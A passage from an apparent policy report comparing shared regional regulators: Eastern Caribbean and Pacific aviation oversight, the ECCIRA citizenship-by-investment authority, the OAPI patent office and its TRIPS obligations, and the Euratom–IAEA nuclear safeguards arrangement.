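ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone compare states' scores with the global average, but PASO's influence on its members' scores is hard to judge. A score covers the whole national system, including the aviation act, the regulations and the follow-up to past findings, which PASO does not control. A good inspection would do little for the score if the government ignored it. Scores can also be old, and an ICAO official said in 2026 that the organisation needed to consider time limits for audit results, although it had not decided anything. A high-scoring member may also have had a better national authority before it joined.

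The main differences between the two bodies follow from who decides.

| | ECCAA | PASO |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A joint directorate older than its members' independence | A new office, created by a treaty that took seven years |
| Ratajczyk's level | 3, with elements of 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Who certifies an airline | ECCAA | The national authority |
| What a member can do without leaving | Delay laws or payments | Decline to use the inspectors or follow their advice |
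| What a member would need if it left | A complete aviation authority | Other inspectors |
| Who is exposed if one member falls behind | All six states, in the FAA's rating | Mainly that member |

### ICAO's plan to recognise regional bodies

If ICAO vouched for a regional body's work, foreign regulators might trust its inspections and governments could delegate to it with more confidence. In 2017 a forum of regional bodies held in Eswatini adopted a strategy for a Global Aviation Safety Oversight System, under which ICAO would assess these bodies and recognise those that qualified. ICAO's Council approved the plan in 2019, and its Assembly of all member states endorsed it.

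*USOAP Insight* (2026), ICAO's newsletter on safety audits, reports that between 2019 and 2023 ICAO replaced recognition, the part of the scheme that mattered most to outsiders, with an assessment score. ICAO renamed the scheme in 2024, and the Assembly confirmed the narrower version in 2025. ICAO now assesses a regional body only if the body volunteers and covers the cost. The score gives states "a measure of confidence" when they delegate tasks.

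The newsletter does not explain the change, but a score fits ICAO's rule on responsibility better than recognition would have. If ICAO had certified a regional body as competent and the body then failed, a state could have blamed ICAO. With a score, each state still has to decide whether the body is good enough and remains responsible for that choice.

Few organisations have taken part in ICAO's assessments. ICAO ran pilot assessments of three bodies before the pandemic, including PASO. The first assessment under the revised scheme, in October 2024, covered only the general organisation and aircraft airworthiness areas of the East African Community's agency. An African body was due to follow by the end of 2026. PASO's annual meeting in May 2026 discussed a proposal to reassess the office in 2027, which would show whether it has improved since its pilot. ICAO also plans simpler fees, which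 should help because the bodies that most need to prove their competence are often the least able to afford an assessment.

ECCAA's standing does not depend on this scheme. ICAO calls ECCAA a "Multistate Civil Aviation Authority" and has given it a seat in a study group on the future of the audit programme, alongside 13 states, the European Commission and the European agency. Members serve in an independent capacity, so ECCAA does not represent its six governments there. Still, ICAO seems willing to work with a joint authority as it would with a national one, as long as each state remains answerable under the convention.

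### Would the six have done better alone?

WiredJA called the shared rating a "collective punishment system". It argued that Antigua could pass every law and hire every expert and still be held back because Dominica or Grenada had missed a deadline. The Antiguan minister made the same point, saying that all the islands had to reach the required level together.

Arithmetic gives the complaint some support, because the chance that every government passes a required law on time can be low even when each one is reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of six governments has a 90 percent chance of passing the law on time and that their chances are independent. The chance that all six succeed is about 53 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, it falls to about 26 percent.

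The governments also have unequal reasons to hurry. The FAA assesses only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or sell seats with a US partner. An island without such an airline would need no rating of its own, so its ministers lose little by delaying. It is probably no coincidence that the first state to gazette the regulations was Antigua, where the new LIAT made its demonstration flights and ECCAA has its headquarters.

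The opposing argument is that none of the six could have earned Category 1 alone. Each would have needed its own trained inspectors, record systems and legal staff, in countries of roughly 50,000 to 180,000 people. ICAO's audit findings suggest that most would have struggled. Nearby Sint Maarten, the Dutch part of a small Caribbean island, lost Category 1 in 2010 and had still not regained it some 15 years later, according to The Daily Herald's *Not to be overlooked*, which described the process as difficult, tedious and expensive. A small authority can also lose most of its expertise at once. One cause of Sint Maarten's loss of Category 1 was that the leaders of the responsible aviation department died in the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, where they were attending a conference.

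WiredJA names the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and the Turks and Caicos Islands as rivals that kept Category 1, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The Turks and Caicos Islands share the British rating, and the Cayman Islands are also a British territory. Only the Bahamas is independent, and it has more than twice as many people as the largest of the six. Its example shows that a small independent country can hold the rating alone, but not that Antigua could.

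The six states probably needed the shared authority to earn the FAA rating, but they lost it in large part because they needed six matching sets of rules. A state that left ECCAA would no longer be held up by slow neighbours, but it would face a worse problem. Giving ECCAA's director general the power to issue technical regulations for all six states is more promising, because a government that did nothing would no longer hold up the others. Separate FAA ratings would also be fairer on the three legal points, where one state's failure is easy to tell from another's. They would not help if ECCAA itself were short of staff, since the same inspectors serve all six states.

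That shortage is a real possibility. By September 2025 ECCAA's headquarters had stood empty for several months because of structural problems. In June 2026 ECCAA was advertising for an airworthiness inspector with expertise in aircraft electronics (OECS 2026). An independent Antiguan authority would also have to find one, as would separate authorities in the other five member states.

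## The Eastern Caribbean regulator for citizenship by investment

In September 2025 Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Lucia agreed to create the Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority (ECCIRA) to regulate their sale of citizenship to foreign investors. The five already shared an aviation authority with one other state. All five parliaments passed the necessary law in under three months. But more than a year later there was no clear sign that ECCIRA had opened, and three of the states had announced that they would close their programmes by January 2030.

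### What the states sell, and who objects

An applicant pays at least $200,000, either to the government or into an approved investment such as real estate, and receives a passport that allows visa-free travel to much of the world. According to IMF figures in Business Standard's *EU pushes Caribbean nations to end Golden Passport schemes*, income from these programmes averaged about 6.5 percent of GDP in the five states between 2019 and 2023. In 2023 it made up nearly a third of their combined revenue excluding grants.

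Other countries bear much of the risk. Hugh Jorgensen of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, argued in The Spokesman-Review's *E.U. tells Caribbean nations* that buyers are really paying for access to other countries. The five states also compete for the same buyers. A government that charged more or checked more slowly would lose customers to its neighbours, and an applicant refused by one state could try another. Strict rules in one state would therefore do little good unless the others had them too, which gave the states a reason to pool regulation besides their shortage of staff.

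Three outside powers pressed for change:

- The United States agreed six principles with the five states in February 2023. As Mondaq's *Why CBI Applications Face Greater Rejection Risk In 2027* lists them, they covered shared treatment of rejected applications, interviews, extra checks by financial intelligence units, independent audits, the recovery of revoked passports and a halt to Russian and Belarusian applications. Washington could restrict entry for the islands' citizens. It could also make banks wary, as it had in 2014, when the Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, issued an advisory about the programme in Saint Kitts and Nevis.
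- The United Kingdom joined the talks in August 2024 and commented on the draft law in July 2025. It could require visas.
- The European Union joined the talks at the same time as the UK and could end visa-free travel to the Schengen area, which covers most of its members. The European Commission objected to high volumes, short processing times and low rejection rates. It estimated that the five states had issued 107,625 passports. In 2024 Antigua and Barbuda rejected 1.7 percent of applications, Saint Lucia 5.3 percent and Dominica 6.5 percent. Low rates do not prove that checks were lax, because agents may turn away weak candidates before they apply. In June 2026 the EU went further and asked the five to end their programmes by 1 June 2028.

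The states promised a regional regulator in a March 2024 memorandum, and a common minimum price of $200,000 took effect that July. They then appointed an Interim Regulatory Commission to prepare the law, as the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank describes in *Caribbean Countries Establish Interim Regulatory Commission for Citizenship by Investment Programmes*. The bank's governor, Timothy Antoine, chaired it, and its other members came from the five governments, the OECS Commission and CARICOM IMPACS. According to McLeod (2025), in *Eastern Caribbean countries to pass landmark law establishing regional regulator*, the public consultations ran from March to July 2025.

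### How a regional agreement becomes national law

Since signing an agreement does not change domestic law, the five governments printed the whole text in a schedule, an annex with the same legal status as the rest of a statute. Grenada Parliament's *Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority Agreement Bill, 2025* (2025) shows how this works:

1. The governments made the agreement on 18 September 2025. It creates ECCIRA, with a council of ministers above it and a board to run it.
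2. Grenada's parliament passed a short act with the agreement as Schedule 1. Section 4 gives the agreement the force of law in Grenada, and section 5 makes the act prevail over any other enactment that conflicts with it.
3. The act adds offences, fines, and a duty on the government to help pay for ECCIRA.
4. The minister responsible for the programme chooses the date on which the act takes effect, which leaves time to appoint staff.
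5. If the states later amend the agreement, the minister updates the schedule by order, without a new act.

The region had used this technique before. Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (2022) republished the model act for the 1983 agreement that founded the bank. The act has a blank for the country's name and refers to the agreement in its schedule.

Unlike a model law, an agreement in a schedule can only be accepted or rejected by parliament, because any change would mean reopening talks with the other states. This keeps the core rules identical but weakens parliamentary control, particularly over later amendments. The Government of Dominica's *Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority Agreement* (2025) has the same opening sections as Grenada's, in the same order, so the governments evidently shared the text of the surrounding act as well.

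Even with this technique, the five sets of national regulations could diverge, as the aviation rules did, because each minister makes the regulations for their own state on the council's recommendation. Most of these regulations stand unless parliament objects, but those that create offences, raise penalties or set fees need its approval.

A common text can also spread mistakes. In Grenada's act, Schedule 2 lists obstruction among the offences that a person may settle by paying a fine to ECCIRA, while section 17 rules out settlement for obstructing an investigation. The act also defines a "regulatory offence" as one that is not criminal, yet obstruction carries up to a year in prison. A lawyer for a fined agent could use both points, probably in more than one country.

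### What ECCIRA can decide

ECCIRA's strongest power is over the businesses involved in the programmes: the agents who submit applications, the firms that check applicants' backgrounds, the developers who build qualifying projects, and promoters. Grenada Parliament's *Grenada Citizenship by Investment (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) gives ECCIRA a veto over their licences. A business applies to the national committee that runs the programme. If the committee is satisfied, it sends the file to ECCIRA, which has 30 days to issue or refuse a "no-objection notice". The minister may grant or renew a licence only after ECCIRA has issued the notice, and a licence granted after a refusal is void for the purposes of the programme. The notice lasts three years. If ECCIRA withdraws an agent's notice sooner and recommends revoking the licence, the minister must do so.

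ECCIRA can also punish these businesses directly. An agent who ignores one of its directives faces a fine of up to $50,000, plus up to $300 for each further day. ECCIRA must first send a notice with the facts and the amount, and allow at least seven business days for a written reply. The agent can appeal to a regional Appeals Tribunal within 21 days. ECCIRA must refer suspected fraud, corruption or money laundering to prosecutors instead of settling the matter with a fine. Lying to ECCIRA can bring a year in prison, but only national courts can convict anyone.

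The 2026 amendment extends regional control to the government itself. Grenada's committee must follow ECCIRA's standards and carry out its decisions. It must also have its accounts audited every year and its operations every two years, by auditors whom ECCIRA approves or by the government's Director of Audit. A business that objects to the committee's enforcement can appeal to ECCIRA, whose ruling can be challenged only through judicial review. That review is especially important because ECCIRA also sets the standards and supervises the committee.

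Sanctions against a committee that does not comply are much slower than those against an agent. ECCIRA issues a notice of non-compliance and normally gives the committee 30 days to respond. It can then publicise the failure, record it in its annual report and impose an action plan. If that fails, its board can recommend that the council cut the number of applicants the state may approve each year or fine the state. After six months, any other member state can take the matter to arbitration. The heaviest sanctions thus depend on ministers whose states all run the same kind of programme, and they may hesitate to punish a neighbour for something they might do themselves.

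| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to grant citizenship | The national government |
| Whether to license an agent | The minister, if ECCIRA does not object |
| How to check and interview applicants | ECCIRA sets the standards, the committee applies them |
| Whether to fine an agent | ECCIRA, with appeal to the tribunal |
| Whether to convict | National courts |
| Whether to fine a national committee or cut its quota | The council of ministers, on the board's recommendation |

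Each state therefore still decides whether to grant or revoke citizenship, and it keeps most of the money. Regional rules, however, limit whom it may approve. Adult applicants must attend an interview, and new citizens must spend 30 days in the country within five years. Grenada may not accept an applicant whom another of the five states has refused, unless ECCIRA agrees in writing that circumstances have changed or that the first refusal was irregular. Every applicant also needs clearance from the Joint Regional Communications Centre, a part of CARICOM IMPACS that screened applicants before ECCIRA existed.

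### Fifteen months after the signing

The governments originally wanted the law in place by October 2025. Dominica's parliament passed it on 14 October, according to the Office of the Prime Minister of Dominica's *Dominica Parliament Passes Bill* (2025), and the assembly in Saint Kitts and Nevis followed on 17 October. Antigua and Barbuda's upper house passed the bill unamended the next week (Antigua.news, *Senate approves landmark bills to strengthen regional CBI oversight and financial compliance*, 2025). Grenada's lower house passed its version on 4 November. Saint Lucia had finished by 1 December, when it was recorded at a meeting with American, British and EU officials that all five countries had ratified. This comes from The Ritz Herald's *Post-EU, the Caribbean Is the Credible Established Route for Citizenship Programmes*, a promotional article, but Harvey Law Group (2026) also describes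 the legislative framework as complete.

The next stage, changing the older national laws to match the agreement, went more slowly. Grenada's parliament had passed legislation on the programme by August 2026, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Moves to strengthen oversight, transparency and regional cooperation with CBI programmes* (2026). This was probably the amendment to its citizenship act. Antigua and Barbuda introduced a parallel bill the same year.

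In October 2026, Mondaq reported that ECCIRA was still expected to open in Grenada late that year. Gulf News' *CBI Index 2026* reported the same month that the 30-day residence rule was not yet operating across the five states. By early December, there was no clear sign that ECCIRA had inspectors at work.

The transition rules give governments a reason not to bring the act into force before ECCIRA's office is ready. Existing agents keep a provisional approval for nine months after the act takes effect, and must apply to ECCIRA within that time. The approval then lapses, even if ECCIRA has not yet reviewed their application. If a minister brought the act into force before ECCIRA had staff to process applications, the country could end up with no approved agents.

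Governments must pay for ECCIRA and, separately, for screening by CARICOM IMPACS. In Grenada, both are charged directly to the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, so they should not have to wait for a yearly vote. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's draft *Agreement Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority* (2025) would also let ECCIRA demand fees and penalties. Income tied to the programmes will shrink as they close.

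If ECCIRA opened in January 2027, it would do so 34 months after the March 2024 memorandum and 16 months after the signing. It would then have about two years of new applications to oversee and three years before the programmes close. Grenada's act has a sunset clause that ends its legal force once all five states have terminated their programmes. Someone who became a citizen in late 2029 would have until 2034 to complete the 30 days, so ECCIRA could lose its powers in Grenada years before anyone could check whether they had done so. If one state kept its programme, the act would remain in force in the others.

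### What the outside governments accepted

None of the three outside powers has treated the new regulator as enough. The closest any came to approval was in February 2026, when the US agency FinCEN withdrew its advisory on Saint Kitts and Nevis. Mondaq links the withdrawal to stricter checks, though FinCEN gave no detailed reason. ECCIRA was not yet operating, so its work cannot have been the cause. Harvey Law Group lists new US immigration policies and a British visa requirement for Saint Lucians among the measures that affected the region in the first half of 2026. Saint Lucia had passed the regional law by then.

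The Commission acknowledged in December 2025 that the five states had improved their checks and exchange of information. But a revised EU rule that took effect on 30 December allows the EU to suspend visa-free travel simply because a country runs an investor citizenship programme, so better regulation cannot remove the objection. Suspension is not automatic and would need a separate EU decision, as Times Caribbean's *EU Sets June 2028 Deadline for Caribbean CBI Programmes, Dominica Reveals!* (2026) points out.

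The heads of government still cited ECCIRA in a joint statement as evidence of good faith and agreed to negotiate together, Walker reports in *Eastern Caribbean CBI nations to send high-level delegation to Brussels*. They won more time, though the regulator may have had little to do with it, since the governments also argued that a sudden closure would damage their economies. In late November Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, and Saint Kitts and Nevis announced that they would stop taking applications around the end of January 2029 and close by January 2030. Grenada published a proposed timetable with the same end date. Saint Lucia was waiting for a reply to a confidential letter.

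The five states created ECCIRA to satisfy political demands from outside governments. No multilateral treaty requires them to regulate these programmes, so no treaty set out their obligations and no international body could rule that they had met them. US approval would not bind the EU, which was free to move from asking for better checks to asking for closure. Each outside government could also deal with the five separately, as the UK did with Saint Lucia. ECCIRA is therefore good evidence that small states can quickly give a regional body binding powers when their income and travel rights are at stake. It provides little evidence on whether a treaty body would accept one regulator in place of five national authorities, because nobody has had to decide this.

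## The single patent office of seventeen African states

The creation of ECCIRA left open whether a treaty body would accept one regulator in place of several national authorities. For patents, governments settled that question in 1970. Seventeen African states share one office, the African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI, from its French name), based in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Each patent it grants gives the holder the exclusive right to make and sell an invention in all seventeen states for up to 20 years, under one common law. The arrangement gave poor administrations a working office, but it also bound the poorest members to patent rules from which world trade law still exempted them.

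### One text as seventeen national laws

Until 1962 the French patent office, INPI, handled patents and trade marks in France's African colonies. In September 1962 twelve newly independent states agreed at Libreville to set up a common office, which became OAPI under the Bangui Agreement of 1977, according to OAPI's *Historical*. As with aviation in the Eastern Caribbean, no government had to close a national office.

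The members are Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Chad, Comoros, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Mauritania, Niger, Senegal and Togo. Adams & Adams' *OAPI Kicks Off 2026 With Strengthened Governance* (February 2026), a law firm's note, still gives the number of members as seventeen. Not all of them are small, since Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire each have more than 25 million people. The members resemble the island states more in their thin administrations than in their size.

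The Bangui Agreement has ten annexes, covering subjects such as patents, trade marks, designs and plant varieties. Under Article 5, the agreement and its annexes serve as the law of each member and override any conflicting national provision (Lowé Gnintedem, 2024, *Implementing the Doha Declaration in OAPI Legislation*). The copyright annex is the exception because it sets only a minimum, which each state may add to. A state that ratifies needs no implementing act. Most members follow the French constitutional tradition, in which a ratified and published treaty ranks above ordinary statutes. The Eastern Caribbean governments had to print the ECCIRA agreement in a schedule to five separate acts to get a similar result.

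An inventor can file in Yaoundé or hand the papers to a national liaison office, which forwards them. Either way, the filing counts in every member state, and the inventor cannot leave any out.

The members have revised the agreement twice. The 1999 version took effect in February 2002. The current version, signed at Bamako in December 2015, took effect on 14 November 2020, according to *Bangui Agreement Instituting an African Intellectual Property Organization*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trade marks. The annexes take effect separately, on dates set by OAPI's director general or the chair of its council of ministers. The annex on trade marks took effect in January 2022 and the one on patents on 1 January 2025 (Kahn 2025, *Guide to the new patent and utility model system for OAPI members*). The annex on the layout of computer chips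 had not taken effect by January 2024.

So the patent law of seventeen countries changed on a single day, with no need for each country to publish the change in its own gazette first. But governments took almost five years to bring the 2015 agreement into force, and its patent rules took another four. Some patents still come under the old rules. The patents in OAPI's *BOPI 12 BR/2025* (2025), the last patent bulletin of that year, came under the 1999 text, while OAPI's *BOPI 01 BR/2026* (2026) published new applications under the 2015 text.

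### Which courts hear the cases

National courts decide whether somebody has infringed a patent. If a company finds copies of its product in Mali and Togo, it sues in both countries, and each government is responsible for enforcing the penalties. The civil courts also hear requests for compulsory licences, which let someone else use an invention without the owner's consent.

Under Article 20 of the 2015 text, a final judgment on a patent's validity in one member state binds all the others. If a court in Togo cancels a patent on a water pump because the pump was on sale before the inventor applied, the patent also loses effect in Senegal and Chad, although no judge there has heard the case. Judgments based on public order or morality are exempt, since those standards differ between countries. Johnson-Ansah (2020), in *L'énigme du principe de territorialité des droits de propriété intellectuelle*,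 treats this exemption as a qualified return to the older principle that intellectual property rights stop at the border.

The rule saves a defendant from fighting the same patent seventeen times. But weak judgments also apply in all seventeen states, so a state can lose a patent, or keep a bad one, because of a case decided in another state's court.

### How other treaties make room for OAPI

Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty of 1970, an inventor files one international application and later asks the offices of the countries where they want protection to decide on it. The treaty gives most of this work to "national Offices", but some states shared an office, and the African one had already been running for six years. Article 2 of the treaty, which Switzerland publishes in French as the *Traité de coopération en matière de brevets* (1970), extends the term "national Office" to "any intergovernmental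 authority" that several states have entrusted with granting regional patents. At least one of those states must be a party to the treaty, and the states must have authorised the authority to take on the powers and obligations of a national office.

Article 3 of the Bangui Agreement gives that authorisation by making OAPI the national office of every member that belongs to the Patent Cooperation Treaty, both for receiving international applications and for deciding on them. Under Article 4 of the treaty, if a regional patent cannot be limited to some members of the group, an applicant who designates one member for such a patent is treated as designating them all. An inventor interested only in Gabon therefore gets protection in Niger as well.

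The states themselves remain parties to the treaty, and OAPI acts as their office. In the Madrid system, which lets a trade mark owner seek protection in many countries with one application, OAPI became a member itself. According to Managing IP's *OAPI adds 17 countries to Madrid Protocol*, it was the second multinational organisation to join, after the European Union's trade mark office, and its accession took effect in March 2015. This step was more contentious, and the news site Moguldom reported that some lawyers in the region argued that the accession and any trade marks registered through it would be invalid. The 2015 revision names OAPI as its members' office under the Madrid Protocol, which should have removed much of the doubt.

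In both cases, a legal text had to provide for the shared office. A definition agreed at the start caused less trouble than an accession whose legal basis lawyers could later dispute.

### Few applications, mostly from abroad

OAPI's workload is small for an organisation that serves seventeen countries. In 1999 it received 341 patent applications, more than 90 percent of them from abroad, according to Deere's *La mise en application de l'Accord sur les ADPIC en Afrique francophone* (2009). In 2005 it granted 374 patents, 42 of them (11 percent) to applicants from member states. The patent numbers in OAPI's *BOPI 01 BR/2025* (2025) and the December bulletin imply that it published about 425 patents in 2025, if the numbering has no gaps. That is only 14 percent more than it granted in 2005.

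Local firms make more use of trade marks. Foreign applicants filed 97 percent of the 1,751 trade mark applications in 1999. But companies based in the member states held 616 of the 2,031 marks filed in 2005, about 30 percent.

Deere put OAPI's staff at around 75, including 25 specialists such as lawyers and scientists. Even this pooled office sent some of its technical work elsewhere. WIPO searched for earlier inventions free of charge, and the European Patent Office or INPI usually handled other parts of the examination. According to Adams & Adams' *OAPI*, a notice on the 2025 fees, applications in practice faced only a check of their form until that year. OAPI did not test whether an invention was new before granting a right that courts in seventeen states had to enforce. Since 2025 new applications have had to pass an examination of their substance, and competitors can oppose them.

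The new procedure costs applicants more. Spoor & Fisher's *OAPI new official fees for patents and utility models* describes higher yearly renewal fees and new charges for examination and opposition. Utility models, a simpler form of protection for modest inventions, remain fairly cheap to apply for. OAPI's *Schedule of taxes applicable to utility models and improvement certificates* lists a filing fee of 20,000 CFA francs, or about €30, with further charges for publication. The filing covers all seventeen countries, so a workshop in Bamako gets protection in a far larger market than a national office could offer for the same money.

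### The exemption that the poorest members gave up

The World Trade Organization's TRIPS Agreement of 1994 sets minimum standards for patents and similar rights. It gave extra time to comply to members that the UN classes as least developed, a group that now includes twelve of OAPI's seventeen members. WTO governments have extended the deadlines several times, but OAPI's common text applied the rules much sooner than required.

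| | WTO exemption for least-developed members | Duty under the OAPI text |
|---|---|---|
| Patents on medicines | To 2006 at first, then to 2016, now to 2033 | From 2002; the 2015 revision lets them opt out until 2033 |
| Other patents | To 2006 at first, then to 2013 and 2021, now to July 2034 | From 2002, with no opt-out |

*The Implementation Game*, by the Oxford researcher Carolyn Deere, compares how developing countries carried out TRIPS, and her 2009 paper covers OAPI in detail. OAPI's four members classed as developing rather than least developed had to comply by January 2000. The 1999 revision, meant to bring the common text into line with TRIPS, took effect in February 2002, two years after their deadline, and also bound the twelve least-developed members. By Deere's count, this exposed the twelve to higher prices about eleven years earlier than TRIPS required, and fourteen years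 earlier for medicines. With the later WTO extensions, the gap for patents outside medicine grows to about 32 years. The uniform text also applied to Equatorial Guinea, which was not in the WTO.

The revision went beyond the TRIPS minimum in other ways. It extended existing patents to 20 years, when many would otherwise have expired after ten. It also let members import a patented product without the owner's consent only from other members. Deere gives the example of Combivir, an HIV drug that in 2002 cost $1.96 a tablet in Togo, $0.94 in Senegal and $0.65 in India. Togo could buy from Senegal but not from India, so it paid 45 percent more than the Indian price.

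The uniform text could have set a later starting date for the poorest members, but OAPI took no step to delay it for them. Governments could also have held back. WTO members extended the exemption for medicines at Doha in November 2001, and by Deere's list of dates, five of the twelve ratified the OAPI text after that, the last in April 2004. The problem was not confined to OAPI. Intellectual Property Watch's *Disparities Seen in Developing Countries TRIPS Implementation* (2007) reported that Deere's list of countries going beyond their TRIPS duties included 14 least-developed ones, among them Cambodia, which has no such regional office.

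Deere considers three other explanations and finds that none is enough alone. OAPI's management described the revision as the members' own choice, after each had weighed its needs. Campaigners blamed pressure from WIPO, France and drug companies. Others thought that the delegates never expected the rules to be applied. Deere puts more weight on who had the expertise. A national office had between three and six specialists and worked with little supervision from the rest of the government. OAPI had far more knowledge, an income from fees, and donors who wanted strict rules early. The fees spare OAPI the arrears that weakened ECCAA, but also leave governments with less control over it. To guard against this danger, ICAO insists that states keep enough expertise to monitor a regional body.

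The members partly restored the exemption in the 2015 revision. Under Article 46, a least-developed member need not apply the rules on medicine patents or confidential test data until 2033, or until it leaves the least-developed class. Lowé Gnintedem points out that the article does not provide for any later WTO extension, and that the wider exemption to 2034 is missing. He also regrets the loss of a clause in the 1999 text that let nationals claim more favourable international rules. He reads that clause as a way for poor states to use their WTO exemptions, but it referred to rules more favourable "in protecting the rights deriving from intellectual property", which a court could easily have read as benefiting only patent owners.

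The practical harm from losing the exemption is harder to establish. According to a study cited by Lowé Gnintedem, eight countries now in OAPI, including Senegal and Togo, used the WTO transition period in the mid-2000s to set aside patents on HIV drugs, but nobody has documented how they did it or with what result. Some governments also imported generic medicines despite the agreement. A state that ignores its own patent law may get the same cheap drugs as a state with an exemption, though its suppliers run a greater legal risk.

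### ARIPO, where members can refuse

The African Regional Intellectual Property Organization (ARIPO) is based in Harare and made up mostly of English-speaking states. Its members share the work but keep their own patent laws and offices. An inventor sends ARIPO one application and names the states where they want protection, and ARIPO examines it for all of them. Under the Harare Protocol, each of those states then has six months to tell ARIPO that the patent will have no effect in its territory.

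| | OAPI | ARIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Patent law | One text in every member | Each member's own |
| Where a grant applies | All members | The states the applicant names, unless they refuse |
| Who can exempt one state from a rule | The members together, by revising the agreement | That state's parliament |

Rwanda, now an ARIPO member, had allowed patents on medicines but used this freedom to exclude them by law in 2009, which no OAPI member could have done alone.

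However, according to a footnote in Lowé Gnintedem's paper, a least-developed state must recognise ARIPO's medicine patents, even if its own law excludes them, unless it notifies ARIPO otherwise. If a two-person office fails to do so, the country ends up with a patent its parliament had ruled out. An automatic exemption would help the smallest administrations more than a right to object case by case, but neither ARIPO nor OAPI offers such an exemption for patents in general.

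### Would they have had an office otherwise?

OAPI's defenders can reply that most of these states would have had no working patent office without it, and the evidence supports them. Mauritania's national office had three employees when the members revised the agreement in 1999. Seventeen offices of that size would each have received much the same few hundred applications a year, mostly from abroad, and none could have employed specialists in chemistry, electronics and mechanics to judge them. Even the shared office had to borrow examiners from Europe. Without OAPI, local firms, which filed nearly a third of the trade marks in 2005, would have had to register their marks separately in each country or leave them unregistered.

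The reply is weaker for patents in the least-developed members. Foreign applicants held about nine in ten patents, and Deere found no marked rise in foreign investment outside the oil sector in the five years after the 1999 text took effect. TRIPS did not yet require these states to grant patents, so they could have gone without a patent office and still complied with WTO rules. But they could also have kept the shared office and started applying its patent rules later than Cameroon did, much as Article 46 now lets them do for medicines.

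## Euratom and the IAEA's acceptance of regional safeguards

The patent treaty's definitions allowed for a shared office, and outsiders had little reason to object, since a badly granted patent does no harm beyond the markets it covers. Nuclear inspection is more sensitive, because if a group of allies checks its own members for bomb-making, its rivals will want to know who checks the group. American and Soviet negotiators spent more than a year on this question while drafting the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. Under the eventual settlement, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) kept its members' nuclear accounts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for many proposed AI agencies, retained the right to check them.

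### How states account for nuclear material

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III.1, accepts safeguards. These are the checks by which the IAEA verifies that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. They are meant to detect diversion early and to deter it by making discovery likely.

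Most safeguards work is bookkeeping. The IAEA's model agreement requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to run a system to account for and control its nuclear material. According to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, this system measures how much material the country receives, produces, ships and loses. The state reports these amounts to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with what they find on site.

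The accounts treat each plant, or part of a plant, as a separate area in which staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. Its books should show 1,010 kg. If staff measure only 1,007 kg at the annual stocktaking, 3 kg are unaccounted for. That is normal if the measurements are accurate to within 5 kg, but somebody has to explain it if they are accurate to within 1 kg.

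A state with reactors needs trained people for safeguards work all year round. Article III.4 of the NPT lets states share this work by allowing them to conclude their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". This wording settled the dispute over Euratom. The IAEA's statute already allowed it to apply safeguards to a multilateral arrangement if the parties asked.

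### The dispute over self-inspection

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded Euratom in 1957 and gave it its own inspectorate. The United States favoured it as a step towards a united Western Europe, while the Soviet Union feared that West Germany would use it to obtain a nuclear bomb.

The first American draft of the NPT, in August 1965, offered a choice between IAEA safeguards and equivalent international ones, which in practice meant Euratom's. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, writes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the Soviet side called this self-monitoring and wanted the treaty to name only the IAEA. Hughes (1967), a State Department intelligence official, reported in an *Intelligence Note* that the Soviets were still insisting on this in April 1967, while West Germany and other Euratom members resisted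 IAEA inspections.

Some American officials shared the Soviet concern. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, told President Johnson that Euratom's procedures were promising but amounted to American allies inspecting one another. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that he trusted Euratom, but other regions might also want to form small "families" of nations that inspected themselves. An American memorandum mentioned a hypothetical "Sovatom" and "Arabatom". Japan objected too, and Sweden and Egypt called for one mandatory system for all non-nuclear states.

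In March 1967 the Americans proposed giving Euratom and the IAEA up to three years to agree on how to verify Euratom's safeguards. If they had not agreed by then, IAEA safeguards would apply. West Germany rejected the proposal. That summer, the Soviet delegate Timerbaev discussed the problem with his American counterpart, George Bunn. Another Soviet delegate, Antyasov, had pointed out to his colleagues that a recent treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America allowed both multilateral and bilateral agreements with the IAEA. Timerbaev suggested a similar formula for the NPT to Bunn, who passed it on to Foster in Washington.

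A history that the U.S. Department of State declassified in 2018 records the expectation that Moscow would refuse the word "multilateral" but probably accept "individually or together with other states". The Soviet ambassador proposed a compromise on 1 September. In October an American ambassador explained to Euratom why Washington accepted it, in a note published as *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel* (1967). He believed the compromise would let Euratom's non-nuclear members negotiate with the IAEA as a group.

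The formula never mentioned Euratom, so West Germany could tell its public that Euratom had survived, and the Soviet Union could say that only the IAEA verified compliance. Moscow also calculated that France, Belgium and the Netherlands did not want a German bomb either and would watch West Germany closely from inside Euratom. But the formula left open how much of the verification the IAEA would do itself. One French journalist thought at the time that the IAEA could hand inspections over to Euratom altogether. The two organisations and Euratom's members still had to negotiate how to divide the work.

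### Who does what under the 1973 agreement

Seven states, Euratom and the IAEA signed their safeguards agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* and others (1973), and it is usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/193. The seven states were Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined Euratom, and all of Euratom's founders except France, which had nuclear weapons and had not signed the NPT.

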